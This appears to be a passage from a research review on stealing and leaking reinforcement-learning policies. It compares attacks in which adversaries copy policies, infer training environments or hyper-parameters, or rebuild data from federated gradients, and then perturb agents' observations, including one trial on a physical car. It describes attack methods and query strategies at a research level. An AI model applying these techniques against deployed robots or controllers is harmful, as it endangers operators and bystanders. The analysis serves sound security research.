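Studies of stealing image classifiers are also hard to compare because they assume attackers with different knowledge. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) sorted 47 papers by what data the attacker had, how detailed the model's outputs were and whether the attacker knew the architecture. This gave 24 combinations. No combination appeared in more than 11 papers, and a quarter appeared in none. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that comparing two stealing methods is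 only meaningful if both attackers know the same things.

Measuring a leak instead requires keeping the method fixed and changing the attacker's knowledge. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber did this on a large scale in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). They trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers, varying the attacker's data, network and query strategy, with query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000. They measured how good the copies were rather than how useful they would be in a later attack, but a chain experiment could use the same design.

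Their results also suggest that fidelity needs its own control. The most accurate of the three classifiers was right on 97.14% of test images, so a perfect classifier built without any access to it would agree with it on 97.14% of them, which looks like a successful theft. The copies reproduced the originals' correct answers much better than their errors, which an attacker couldn't have learned from the task alone. This is less clear-cut for policies, because two agents can play equally well and still choose different actions.

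### Why random noise is too weak a baseline

Random noise is the easiest baseline to run, and it is useful for checking that the direction of a perturbation matters. But an attacker who can simulate the task can often do much better without a leak, by transferring perturbations from their own agent. Xiao and colleagues classify this attack as requiring access to the original training environment, but no knowledge of the victim's network and no queries to it.

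If researchers compare an attack that uses a stolen copy with noise alone, the gain they attribute to the leak includes everything the attacker learned from the simulator. Noise is a fair baseline only when an attacker without the leak has no way to practise the task.

### From full access to an agent trained another way

In 2017, two years before Behzadan and Hsu attacked a policy through a copy, Huang and colleagues tested attackers who used their own agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, the actor-critic method A3C, and TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then attacked each policy with fast-gradient perturbations from three sources.

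| Source of the gradients | What the attacker knows about the victim | Effect on the victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | Everything, including the weights | Largest drop |
| Another policy trained with the same algorithm | The algorithm, its settings and the network architecture | Smaller drop |
| A policy trained with a different algorithm | Neither the algorithm nor its settings | Smallest drop, but still significant in most games |

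Huang and colleagues state this order in the text but show the size of each loss only in charts. The attackers without the weights never observed the victim, so the gap between attacks using the victim's own gradients and attacks using those of a same-algorithm policy is the most that stealing the policy could have added. The further gap to a different-algorithm policy is roughly the value of knowing how the owner trained the victim, which Chen and colleagues later tried to infer from behaviour with a classifier. Every policy in the study used the same network architecture, which gave even the least informed attacker help that a real outsider might lack.

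An attacker who had an agent's weights could often cut its score by half or more by changing each pixel by 0.1% of its range. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, so the attacker would have to add it after that conversion.

For one kind of perturbation, knowing less about the victim hardly mattered. The attacker concentrated the same total change on the most influential inputs instead of spreading it across all of them. With 28,224 inputs and an average change of 0.1%, the total is about 28, enough to switch 28 inputs from black to white. For most combinations of game and algorithm, these perturbations worked nearly as well when the attacker computed them on an agent trained with a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues don't explain why, but one of their examples suggests a reason. In Pong, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.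 Any agent that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, so a fake one should mislead it whatever algorithm trained it.

Perturbations also transfer between newer kinds of robot policy. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on five types of policy that had learned from demonstrations. White-box attacks reduced average task success by at least 65%, and transferred attacks reduced it by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the smallest effect of a white-box attack and the others are the largest effects of transferred attacks.

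### How much full access adds depends on the attack

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) report exact scores for a similar comparison in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. They ran nine attacks on Breakout agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. Each attack had full access to the victim in one test and used surrogates trained with other algorithms (A2C, ACER and ACKTR) in another. The surrogates learned from the game rather than from the victim, so the attacker in the second test effectively had its own agents but no leaked information.

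The table averages the scores of the four victims, which earned about 395 points when undisturbed. Lower scores mean stronger attacks. The last column was calculated from unrounded values.

| Attack | How it works | Score with full access | Score with own agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Perturbs every step | 36 | 124 | 88 |
| Skip | Perturbs only when the estimated value is high | 35 | 92 | 56 |
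| PA-AD | Learns the most damaging direction by reinforcement learning | 53 | 109 | 55 |
| TSGE | Steers the victim with a deceptive policy | 20 | 60 | 39 |
| PIA | Trains an adversary in a zero-sum game | 39 | 67 | 27 |
| AdvRL-GAN | Trains a network to generate perturbations | 28 | 45 | 17 |
| AAT, the temporal attack | Uses the history of the episode | 7 | 23 | 16 |
| S-T | Perturbs when the best and worst actions differ most | 54 | 69 | 15 |
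| EDGE | Optimises perturbations for a few critical steps | 46 | 59 | 13 |

Attacks removed 13 to 88 fewer points when the attacker had no access to the victim, a difference of 3% to 22% of the undisturbed score. The fast gradient sign method weakened the most, but it still removed more than two-thirds of the victims' points without any leak. The choice of method often mattered more than access. The temporal attack did more damage using the attacker's own agents than seven of the eight older methods did using the victim's weights.

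He and colleagues attribute the losses to biased surrogates. The surrogate's gradients don't match how the victim makes decisions, and the perturbations overfit to the surrogate, exploiting weaknesses the victim may not have. The problem is worse for a method that searches hard for the best perturbation, because an error in the surrogate can make a poor perturbation look highly effective.

Their temporal attack tries to limit this. The attacker records many attacks on the surrogate and estimates how much better each perturbation did than expected in that state, which is its advantage $A$. It then shrinks large estimates:

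$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a perturbation with a true advantage of 1 gets a weight of 0.50, and one whose advantage the surrogate wrongly estimates at 10 gets 0.91. With the weighting, the error makes the bad perturbation look less than twice as good rather than ten times as good. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learns to use the recent states, actions and perturbations to produce perturbations with high weighted advantage. He and colleagues report that the weighting generally improved the attack, and improved it in every test with a surrogate.

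If this explanation is right, a stolen copy of the policy is valuable partly because it lets an attacker use a cruder method. Keeping the policy secret would then protect well against the fast gradient sign method but very little against the temporal attack. Fan and colleagues found the same dependence on method outside Breakout, when they removed victim access from attacks on a real robot.

The surrogate's training algorithm seems to have mattered little here. Under the transferred fast-gradient attack, the four victims kept between 31% and 33% of their scores, although DQN, which one victim used, belongs to a different family from the three surrogate algorithms. He and colleagues also say that the choice of surrogate made little difference to the temporal attack. In Chen and colleagues' Pong test, surrogates that shared the victim's algorithm did far better than others, but those surrogates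 were also copies of the victim.

The Breakout comparison doesn't include random noise, and Inkawhich and colleagues found that small amounts of noise could ruin ordinary Atari agents, so some of the damage may not have required a surrogate. The temporal attack also observes the victim's actions. The published procedure stores them during the episode and uses them to choose the next perturbation.

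### Recordings from other policies

Since a home-trained agent can do so much damage, an attacker may mostly need information about the task. Fan and colleagues tested this with their attack on safe controllers, which normally recovers a safety rule from 20 recorded episodes of the victim. They instead used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, which they call the donor, and left the other settings unchanged. They tested 11 donor-target pairs across the four Bullet tasks at three perturbation limits, for a total of 33 conditions.

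The donor's recordings typically led to about the same safety cost as the target's own, with a median donor-to-target ratio of 1.03. In CarCircle, the two costs differed by no more than 12.5 in any of the 12 conditions. Donors' recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 conditions, and the targets' own did so in 19.

Donor recordings did better than the targets' own partly because of CarRun. Violations occur in only 0.04% to 0.06% of steps in that task, and the attacker failed to recover a working rule from the targets' own recordings. When two CarRun policies served as donors for each other, the attack worked on both. At a perturbation limit of 0.10, the cost rose from 4.9 to 102.4 for one target and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. Some differences are therefore much larger than the median, and an attacker whose first set of recordings fails can try another.

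In these simulations, knowledge of the task was what helped the attacker. Keeping one victim's recordings secret would have done very little to protect it as long as recordings of another safe policy were available. Training the victims differently doesn't seem to have protected them either. Fan and colleagues used recordings of undefended policies to attack victims trained to resist perturbations, and their attacks still beat random noise in 40 of 54 conditions.

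Some secrecy may still be useful despite these results. Fan and colleagues only tested transfer between donors and targets that shared the same task and dynamics, and even then it failed in one direction for one DroneRun pair. If a company runs the only robot that does a particular job, its recordings may be an attacker's only source of task knowledge.

The result also may not apply to attacks that exploit one policy's particular mistakes. A recovered safety rule describes what safe policies have in common, whereas an opponent trained to beat one player may depend on how that particular player behaves.

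### Using the queries for the attack itself

An attacker who can interact with the victim may not need to copy it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) studies attackers who want a victim to behave in a particular way, such as a self-driving car taking a detour past a certain shop. The attacker uses imitation learning on demonstrations of the desired behaviour to find perturbations that make the victim reproduce it.

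Yamabe and colleagues' attacker trains a rule for perturbing the victim's observations so that the victim imitates the demonstrations, rather than training a copy of the victim. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. But Fan and colleagues point out that the victim has to take part in the training, which they count as querying it.

This possibility affects which control a study needs. An owner deciding whether to block queries should compare against an attacker who has no contact with the victim. A researcher who claims that copying makes queries dangerous should compare against an attacker who makes the same number of queries but uses them directly for the attack. If that attacker does as well as one who copies the policy, then limiting queries would help but making the policy harder to copy would not.

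*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) combines imitating the victim with training against it. The attacker controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game and can't alter the victim's observations. The attacker trains an imitation model to predict the victim's moves and uses the predictions to improve the opponent's training. To isolate what the predictions add, one would train the same opponent without them, against the same victim and for equally long, so that the amount of contact with the victim is the same.

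### Calculating the gain for four attackers

The following numbers are invented. A victim scores 1,000 points when undisturbed. Four attackers have the same perturbation limit. One sends noise, and the other three use the same fast-gradient method. The attacker with its own agent and the attacker with a copy of the victim have the same simulator and computing budget.

| Attacker (invented numbers) | Victim's average score | Drop in score, $D$ | Extra drop over noise | Extra drop over own agent |
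|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 950 | 50 | 0 | −350 |
| Own agent, trained without the victim | 600 | 400 | 350 | 0 |
| Extracted copy of the victim | 500 | 500 | 450 | 100 |
| White-box access | 350 | 650 | 600 | 250 |

The gain from extracting the copy is

$$D_{\text{copy}} - D_{\text{own agent}} = 500 - 400 = 100$$

A paper that tested only noise as a baseline could truthfully report that the copy did ten times as much damage. But the copy did 25% more damage than the attacker's own agent. Stealing the actual weights would have added 250 points to the damage done with that agent, so the copy provided 40% of the gain available from full access. The remaining 60% gives the owner an idea of how much more damage attackers could do if they learned to make better copies.

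If the attacker has no simulator and noise is the best remaining option, the gain from the copy is 450 points.

A difference of 100 points can also arise by chance. Suppose the victim's score varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 200. With ten episodes per attacker, the number that Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues averaged for each result, the standard error of the difference is

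$$\sqrt{\frac{200^2}{10} + \frac{200^2}{10}} \approx 89$$

The 95% confidence interval is then roughly −75 to 275 points, so the experiment couldn't rule out that the copy was useless. With 100 episodes per attacker, the interval narrows to about 45 to 155.

Researchers would need to compare averages over several home-trained agents and several copies, because one home-trained agent may happen to have gradients close to the victim's, and one copy may be unusually poor. They would also need to count each trained model, rather than each episode, as one observation, since running more episodes wouldn't correct for these chance differences between models.

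## Experiments that measure a leak without a later attack

Researchers who study leaks in reinforcement learning often end their experiments once the attacker has the information. They report how accurately they recovered a training record, a floor plan or a policy, and mention later attacks only as a possibility. Such experiments can't measure how much the leak helps a later attack, but they show what information an attacker could use in one and how much access the attacker needs to obtain it. In some cases, the attacker needs so much access that they could skip the leak step and attack directly.

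### Recognising training trajectories

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, thought that membership inference did not apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error keeps producing new data during training. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by attacking policies trained on a fixed set of trajectories, which another policy had recorded while exploring. A hospital that trained a dosing policy on old patient records would also be using a fixed dataset.

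Their attacker has a trajectory and wants to know whether the owner trained on it. The attacker can run the victim and record its actions, but can't see inside it. The victims controlled three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They had learned through batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which favours actions similar to those in the recordings. The attack has four steps:

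1. The attacker collects its own trajectories with the same kind of exploring agent, and trains a shadow policy on them with the victim's algorithm.
2. It runs the shadow policy and pairs each resulting trajectory with a recorded one that starts in the same state. The label is 1 if the shadow policy trained on the recorded trajectory and 0 if it didn't.
3. It throws away the states and rewards, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the two sequences of actions.
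4. It pairs the real victim's behaviour with the trajectory in question and applies the classifier.

In a "collective" version, the classifier judges 50 pairs together. The table shows how often each version was right, averaged over five runs.

| Longest trajectory allowed | Hopper, single | Hopper, 50 together | HalfCheetah, single | HalfCheetah, 50 together | Ant, single | Ant, 50 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
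| 10 steps | 67% | 72% | 55% | 65% | 62% | 88% |
| 50 steps | 76% | 89% | 70% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| 100 steps | 82% | 96% | 79% | 86% | 71% | 97% |
| 200 steps | 83% | 95% | 81% | 96% | 79% | 98% |

Hopper reached 84% and 97% with trajectories of up to 500 steps. The accuracies in the paper's abstract, above 84% and 97% for all three tasks, are somewhat higher than those in its tables. Judging trajectories together helped only when there were enough of them. It did worse than judging them singly with five or fewer trajectories in Hopper, ten or fewer in Ant and fewer than 25 in HalfCheetah. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute this to the different network used for collective judgments.

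These accuracies overstate how well the classifier would do in a realistic search, where few candidates would be members. For single Hopper trajectories of up to 500 steps, the classifier found 75% of the members, and 92% of the trajectories it flagged were members. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, the classifier wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the non-members. At that rate, if only one candidate in 100 were a member, roughly nine out of ten flagged trajectories would be false alarms.

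Longer trajectories made the attack more accurate, for two possible reasons. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that longer episodes produce better policies, whose behaviour is more predictably related to the training data. A longer trajectory also gives the classifier more actions to compare. The experiments changed both at once, so they can't separate the two explanations.

They also tested whether the order of the actions matters by training the classifier on artificial trajectories made of actions drawn at random from the whole batch. Its accuracy fell clearly in all three tasks. This is slightly surprising because BCQ itself learns from shuffled steps, sampled from a store called a replay buffer. But a policy that has learned what to do in each state will tend to reproduce the recorded sequence when it meets those states in order, so shuffling the training data doesn't hide the sequence.

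It is less certain that the classifier recognises individual trajectories. A BCQ policy acts much like the agent that collected its data. If one agent collected the members and another collected the non-members, the classifier could tell them apart by the collector's style, and 50 trajectories in the same style would be especially easy to classify. It is unclear from the published description which agents collected the non-members. A test with members and non-members from the same agent would answer the question.

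### What membership might add to an attack

Gomrokchi and colleagues treat membership as a privacy problem and don't attack their victims afterwards. Membership information might help an attacker in at least three ways, but these are conjectures, and none of the leak studies discussed here tests them.

An attacker might look for situations that the training data didn't cover, since a policy that learned from recordings is likely to be least reliable there. If the classifier rejects every recording of a cart near the right-hand end of the track, the training data may have included few such recordings. But the absence of one trajectory is weak evidence, because an almost identical one may have been in the data. This attack already requires the ability to run the victim, so the attacker could also start it in unusual situations and watch for mistakes.

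Membership inference seems better suited to poisoning. Someone who has slipped altered trajectories into a public collection knows which records to test, and a positive result would suggest that the owner had trained on them and that the attack was worth continuing. However, a poisoner may need to alter very little. The 0.025% of training data that Kiourti and colleagues changed would be two or three trajectories out of 10,000, far fewer than the 50 that gave the best accuracies for membership inference. The poisoner could also show the victim the trigger and see how it responds, at some risk of being noticed.

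An attacker with a large pool of recordings might instead use a membership test to choose training data for a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that the loss of a complex model varies a lot with its particular training data, so a surrogate that shares the victim's data might have gradients closer to the victim's. But the membership test requires recordings of the victim's own behaviour, and the attacker could train the surrogate on those. Fan and colleagues' attacks also worked about as well with recordings of other safe policies as with the victim's own, which suggests that the gain would be small. An experiment could measure the gain by comparing this attacker with one who picks the same number of recordings from the pool at random.

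### Recovering the training environment

Pan and colleagues looked for traces of the training environment in the trained policy. They had noticed that a DQN agent trained to walk around obstacles on a grid took the same detour after they removed the obstacles. The agent had memorised the map, so its actions revealed it.

In the first experiment, the attacker tries to recover a floor plan from a navigation policy. The researchers generated 20 plans of 7 by 7 cells. The agent sees only its distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, not the plan itself. The attacker can query the policy and knows the reward, the possible states and the starting positions. It also knows some rules about the buildings, for instance that walls are one cell thick and that an agent can reach every free cell from every other.

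The attacker works backwards from the policy. It proposes a plan $M$, trains a policy $\pi^*_M$ on it, and counts the states in which that policy agrees with the victim's:

$$\text{Score}(M) = \sum_{s} \Delta\big(\pi(s), \pi^*_M(s)\big)$$

For a DQN victim, $\Delta$ is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't. For a victim that reveals the probability of each action, $\Delta$ is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are almost equal. The attacker can't try every arrangement of the 49 cells, because each cell is either wall or free space and there are more than 500 trillion combinations. Instead, it uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best plans, splices pairs of them together, flips each cell with a probability of 5% and repeats. The table shows the average share of cells that each search method got right.

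| Search method | Victim reveals only its action (DQN) | Victim reveals action probabilities (policy gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 81.6% | 71.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.6% | 95.8% |

The best result got about two of the 49 cells wrong. Random search alone got more than 60% right, which is the practical baseline for comparison. Hiding the action probabilities would make the attack harder but would not stop it.

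In the second experiment, the attacker has a list of candidate environments and wants to know which one the owner trained in, for example whether a Hopper had a heavy torso or slippery joints. The attacker trains several shadow policies for each candidate, runs every shadow policy in every candidate environment, and records the mean and variance of its return. With six candidates this gives 12 numbers per policy, and a linear classifier learns to predict the training environment from them. The attacker then runs the victim policy in all six environments and applies the classifier to its 12 numbers.

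The attack identified the right candidate 81% of the time for Hopper and 82% for HalfCheetah, with six candidates each, and 89% of the time for a walking robot with nine. In the driving simulator TORCS, it identified the right one of five levels of road friction 94% of the time. Guessing would succeed 11% to 20% of the time. The attacker needs the whole pattern of performance across the candidates because a policy doesn't always do best where it trained. A policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough ones.

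The obvious use for a recovered environment is to train a surrogate in it. Pan and colleagues don't test this, although their floor-plan search already produces a surrogate. To score the best plan, the attacker has to train a policy on it, and the search selects for agreement with the victim's actions. The attacker could then compute perturbations on that policy without training another. The right control would be a policy trained on a random floor plan that obeys the same rules.

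In the second experiment, the leak may help less because the attacker already has a simulator for every candidate environment. It could train one surrogate in each and look for a perturbation that fools all of them. The leak would help only if this perturbation were noticeably weaker than one designed for the right environment. How much two misplaced walls or the wrong friction would degrade a surrogate remains an open question, because in the studies where attackers trained their own surrogates, Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues used exactly the victim's game.

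Xu, Qu and Rabinovich's poisoning attack on the hilly grid offers some indirect support, because it is a chain in which the attacker inferred the environment. But the attacker inferred the victim's behaviour at the same time, so the result doesn't show what environment inference contributed.

A policy's inputs can also leak. *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models* (2023) infers from trajectories which variables a policy observes and their values, and reports a high success rate. An attacker who learned that a robot relied on a particular sensor would know which signal to tamper with, though this is again conjecture.

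### Inferring the training settings

Before training starts, the owner chooses hyper-parameters such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the size of the network. Hyper-parameters are harder to infer than the algorithm family, which Chen and colleagues recognised from action sequences, because several of them can affect behaviour in overlapping ways. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-Parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called HyperInfer. The attacker generates states on which differently trained policies are likely to disagree, shows them to the victim and infers the hyper-parameters from its actions.

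Accuracy passed 90% in some cases, including for PPO agents in CartPole, according to the paper's 2025 summary on the website of CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Such accuracy is more impressive if the attacker had ten possible values to choose from than if it had two.

The same kind of theft has a longer history in supervised learning. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes attacks that recover a classifier's architecture or its regularisation coefficient, a setting that limits overfitting. It also covers a method by Tramèr and colleagues that recovers the model's parameters by solving equations. That method needs the model's confidence values, so it wouldn't work on a policy that returns only an action.

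Of these leak studies, only the one by Du and colleagues partly addresses the attack step. According to the summary, they explore how knowing the hyper-parameters can help with more sophisticated attacks, but it gives no figures. Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues, who made the closest comparisons, disagree on how much the surrogate's algorithm matters. Neither group changed one setting at a time, so their results don't show how much knowing the learning rate or the network size alone would help an attacker.

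Some settings, such as the discount factor, might matter more for poisoning. Suppose an attacker tries to lure a learning agent with a false reward of 10 points that arrives 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values the reward at $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$ points. With 0.9, the value is about 0.0003 and the agent will ignore it. Knowing the discount factor could help the attacker avoid placing the reward too far away. But an attacker without that knowledge could place the reward as close as possible, so the knowledge would help mainly when the attacker can only place distant rewards.

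### Rebuilding training data from shared gradients

Federated learning lets many devices train one model without pooling their data. Each device computes a gradient, which describes how the model should change to fit that device's data, and sends only the gradient to a central server. The server combines the gradients and returns an updated model. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) tested what the server's operator could learn from a single gradient.

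The simulated robot moves around a home to get a better view of a chosen object. At each step it receives a colour image and a depth image, both 150 by 150 pixels, and four numbers that mark the object's position in the image, then chooses one of seven movements. The operator follows the protocol but tries to infer private information, and it knows the model's parameters because it distributes them.

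A DQN agent's action is easy to read from the gradient. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted value $\hat{Q}$ of the chosen action and a target $Q$, so it doesn't depend on the predicted values of the other six actions. The network's last layer has seven bias terms, each a constant added to one action's value, and only the chosen action's bias has a nonzero gradient. If the gradient for the third bias is $-0.8$, the robot took the third action, and since the derivative of $(\hat{Q} - Q)^2$ is $2(\hat{Q} - Q)$, the target was 0.4 higher than the prediction.

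The images take more work. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient $\hat{g}$ that this fake observation would produce, and adjusts the observation until $\hat{g}$ points in the same direction as the real gradient $g$. It minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle \hat{g}, g \rangle}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert_2 \, \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

plus a penalty on noisy images, over 20,000 rounds. It recovers the four position numbers first and the images afterwards. When Li and colleagues tried to recover everything together, the results were much worse.

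The attack identified the correct action in all 240 samples, which came from 120 room layouts. For DQN agents, the recovered predicted and target values had an average error below 1.1%. For agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the recovered returns were almost exact. The next table gives the similarity between the recovered and original images, where 1 means identical.

| Recovered image | DQN | REINFORCE |
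|---|---|---|
| Colour image, robot with both cameras | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Depth image, robot with both cameras | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Depth image, robot with a depth camera only | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The colour images were often good enough for a person to recognise the room. Removing the colour camera made the room's shape and size easier to steal because, as Li and colleagues explain, the attacker then has fewer unknown numbers to recover.

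The conditions favoured the attacker. Each gradient came from one sample, and the network was untrained. A real robot would normally average the gradients of many samples before sending anything, which may remove the single non-zero entry that reveals the action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had to keep the batches small to get good reconstructions.

The experiments don't use the recovered data to attack a robot, and the attacker, who operates the server, may not need it. The operator already has white-box access to the model, so it doesn't need a surrogate. A dishonest operator could also send the robots a corrupted model. The recovered rooms would be useful for choosing perturbations that work in a particular home, or for building a simulator of it. An experiment could measure that benefit by comparing the operator with an attacker who has the same model but practises in generic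 rooms.

Recovered steps might be more useful to someone who gets the data second-hand, without the model. Attackers in several recording-based experiments started with roughly the same states, actions and returns that such steps contain. But Li and colleagues reconstructed only 240 samples, while Inkawhich and colleagues used millions of images for each Atari proxy.

### Copying a policy without its environment

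Most attackers who copy a policy watch it at work or run it in a simulator. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) considers an attacker who can do neither. The victim is a controller that receives a list of numbers, for example over a network, and returns an action. The attacker can send it any numbers but doesn't know what they stand for, what values are normal, how the environment responds or what the reward is. Queries are hard to choose because one input might be an angle that stays between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, and another a motor speed in the thousands. Queries in the wrong range reveal only how the victim behaves in situations that never occur in practice.

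Zhuang's method, Stealthy Imitation, finds the right range by looking for the states in which the victim is hardest to copy. This should work because training makes a policy's behaviour complicated in the states it encounters, and its behaviour is simpler elsewhere. To test this, Zhuang generated 600 guesses at the victim's states for each of three simulated robots, at varying distances from the truth, and trained a copy on each guess. Copies trained on closer guesses had larger errors, with rank correlations between error and distance of $-0.78$ to $-0.84$.

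The attacker begins by assuming that every input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws states from these curves, asks the victim for its actions and trains a copy. A second network then learns to tell the victim's actions from the copy's. Each state $s_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is high if the second network easily recognises the victim's action there. The attacker uses the weights to update the mean and variance of each input:

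$$\mu' = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i - \mu')^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For example, suppose one input took the values 0, 1 and 2 in three queries, and the copy was much worse on the last, so the weights are 1, 1 and 4. The mean moves from 1 to $(0 + 1 + 8)/6 = 1.5$, so the next queries will center on a higher value. The attacker repeats this many times, keeps the curves on which a freshly trained copy had the largest error, and draws its remaining queries from them to train the final copy.

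On average, this reduced the distance between the estimated and true distributions by 81%. After 5 million queries in Hopper, the copy earned 97% of the victim's return, while the best other method reached 70%. After 50 million queries, the copies earned 98% in Hopper, 101% in the two-legged Walker2D and 47% in HalfCheetah.

Zhuang also attacked policies that independent developers had published for the Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm. The chapter calls this "real-world robot policy stealing", but the arm was simulated. With 10 million queries, the copies achieved about 100% of the victim's performance at reaching for a point and 70% at picking up and placing an object. They reached only about 21% at sliding an object to a target, even though the estimated states had moved much closer to the true ones. The copy mostly learned to wait, because in this task the arm does its important work in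 the first moments and then waits.

Querying a physical controller five million times would take about 28 hours at 50 queries a second, and 50 million queries would take more than 11 days. If the owner updates the policy without changing its training conditions, the attacker can reuse the estimated range of inputs. The attacker used nearly the same network architecture as the victim. Using other architectures gave about equally good estimates of the range but less consistent returns.

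All of Zhuang's success figures are returns, which don't measure fidelity, or how closely the copy's behavior matches the victim's. The Walker2D copy scored slightly higher than its victim, so the two policies can't have behaved identically. Someone planning an attack would want to know how often the two policies' actions agree and how closely their gradients match, but Zhuang reports neither.

Zhuang says that a thief could use the copy to design attacks that cause operational failures or physical damage, but doesn't test one. A copy could be especially valuable here because this attacker can't train a surrogate on their own. But an attacker normally needs access to the victim's sensor readings to perturb observations, and anyone who can read them no longer has to guess their range. Stealthy Imitation would therefore be most useful to an attacker who is preparing an attack before gaining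 that access, or who can disturb a sensor without reading it.

### Which leaks have the best-supported second step

The table ranks the leaks by how much evidence there is that the information would improve a later attack.

| Rank | Leak | Attack step it could serve | Closest test of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy copied without its environment | Designing perturbations on the copy | Behzadan and Hsu and Xiao and colleagues attacked victims through copies, but made them from realistic observations |
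| 2 | Training algorithm and settings | Training a surrogate that matches the victim | Chen and colleagues inferred the algorithm before attacking, but copied the policy too |
| 3 | Training environment | Training a surrogate in a reconstruction | Surrogates from the exact environment work well, but there is no such test with an inferred one |
| 4 | Training data recovered from gradients | Training a surrogate on recovered steps | Attacks built on ordinary recordings, with far more data |
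| 5 | Membership of a trajectory | Finding weak spots, confirming poisoning, choosing data | None in these studies |

Copying ranks first by a small margin because it helped in Xiao and colleagues' TORCS experiment even though all the surrogates used the victim's algorithm. The evidence on algorithms is mixed, and there is even less for settings such as the learning rate. Environment inference could move up most easily, since Pan and colleagues' search already produces the surrogate needed to test it in a later attack.

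## A robot trial and cases from deployed systems

The attack chains described so far ran in simulators, where an attacker gets exact readings and can practise as often as it likes. Fan and colleagues also tested their attack on a small physical car. The attack uses recordings of safe behaviour to make a robot act unsafely. Outside the laboratory, the closest cases involve Go programs, an e-mail filter, translation services and a language model.

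### A small car on an indoor track

The car drove segments of up to 300 control steps from a fixed starting point. Its policy had learned on the car itself to drive fast and stay on the track, while exceeding 0.36 metres per second on at most 5% of steps. A separate network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy used these numbers, along with the car's speed and turning rate, to choose the throttle and steering.

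The attacker changed each of the 130 numbers by at most 0.1 before they reached the policy. To do this, the attacker must already control software between the camera and the policy. Fan and colleagues didn't try to fool the camera by changing the scene, and it is unclear whether any physical change could produce the numbers the attack needs. An attacker with this much control could perhaps freeze or replace the readings, so keeping the changes small would mainly help the attack go unnoticed.

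The segment ended when an operator judged that the car had left the track. The cost is the share of the 300 steps on which the car drove or turned too fast, and it also counts any steps the car missed after leaving the track.

| Attack | Source of gradients | Segments ending off the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Change the chosen action as much as possible | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
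| Change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Break the recovered safety rule | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Raise the victim's own estimate of future cost | Victim's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Change the chosen action as much as possible | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Break the recovered safety rule | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The three surrogate attacks used the same surrogate but had different aims. Two pushed the car towards a different action, whether or not that action was dangerous, and together drove it off the track in 10 of 25 segments. The third aimed to break the recovered rule and did so in 17 of 19 segments, which suggests that the rule was useful on a real machine. But the surrogate also came from the recordings, so even the simpler attackers benefited somewhat from the leak. The trial did not include an attacker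 who prepared without recordings.

The mean costs mostly reflect how early the car left the track. With the full attack, the median segment lasted 93 steps. A car that leaves at step 93 has a cost of at least $207/300 = 69\%$, even if it never broke the speed limit. The cost therefore isn't separate evidence that the attack caused speeding.

With 19 segments, the 95% confidence interval for the full attack's exit rate is about 67% to 99%. For the simpler surrogate attacks, it is about 21% to 61%. Five segments with noise are too few to rule out an exit rate of 50%, but a second test with a larger perturbation limit adds evidence. In that test, noise caused no exits in nine segments, while the full attack with the victim's gradients caused exits in nine of nine.

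These intervals treat each segment as an independent trial, so they may be too narrow. Fan and colleagues didn't interleave the runs, so a draining battery or a change in the light could have affected one method more than another. But they ended every session with an undisturbed run, and the car stayed on the track in all 20 of those segments, so it wasn't simply breaking down. The full attack also had the higher mean cost in all four within-session comparisons. The results are good evidence that the attack worked on this car, though they come from one policy on one track.

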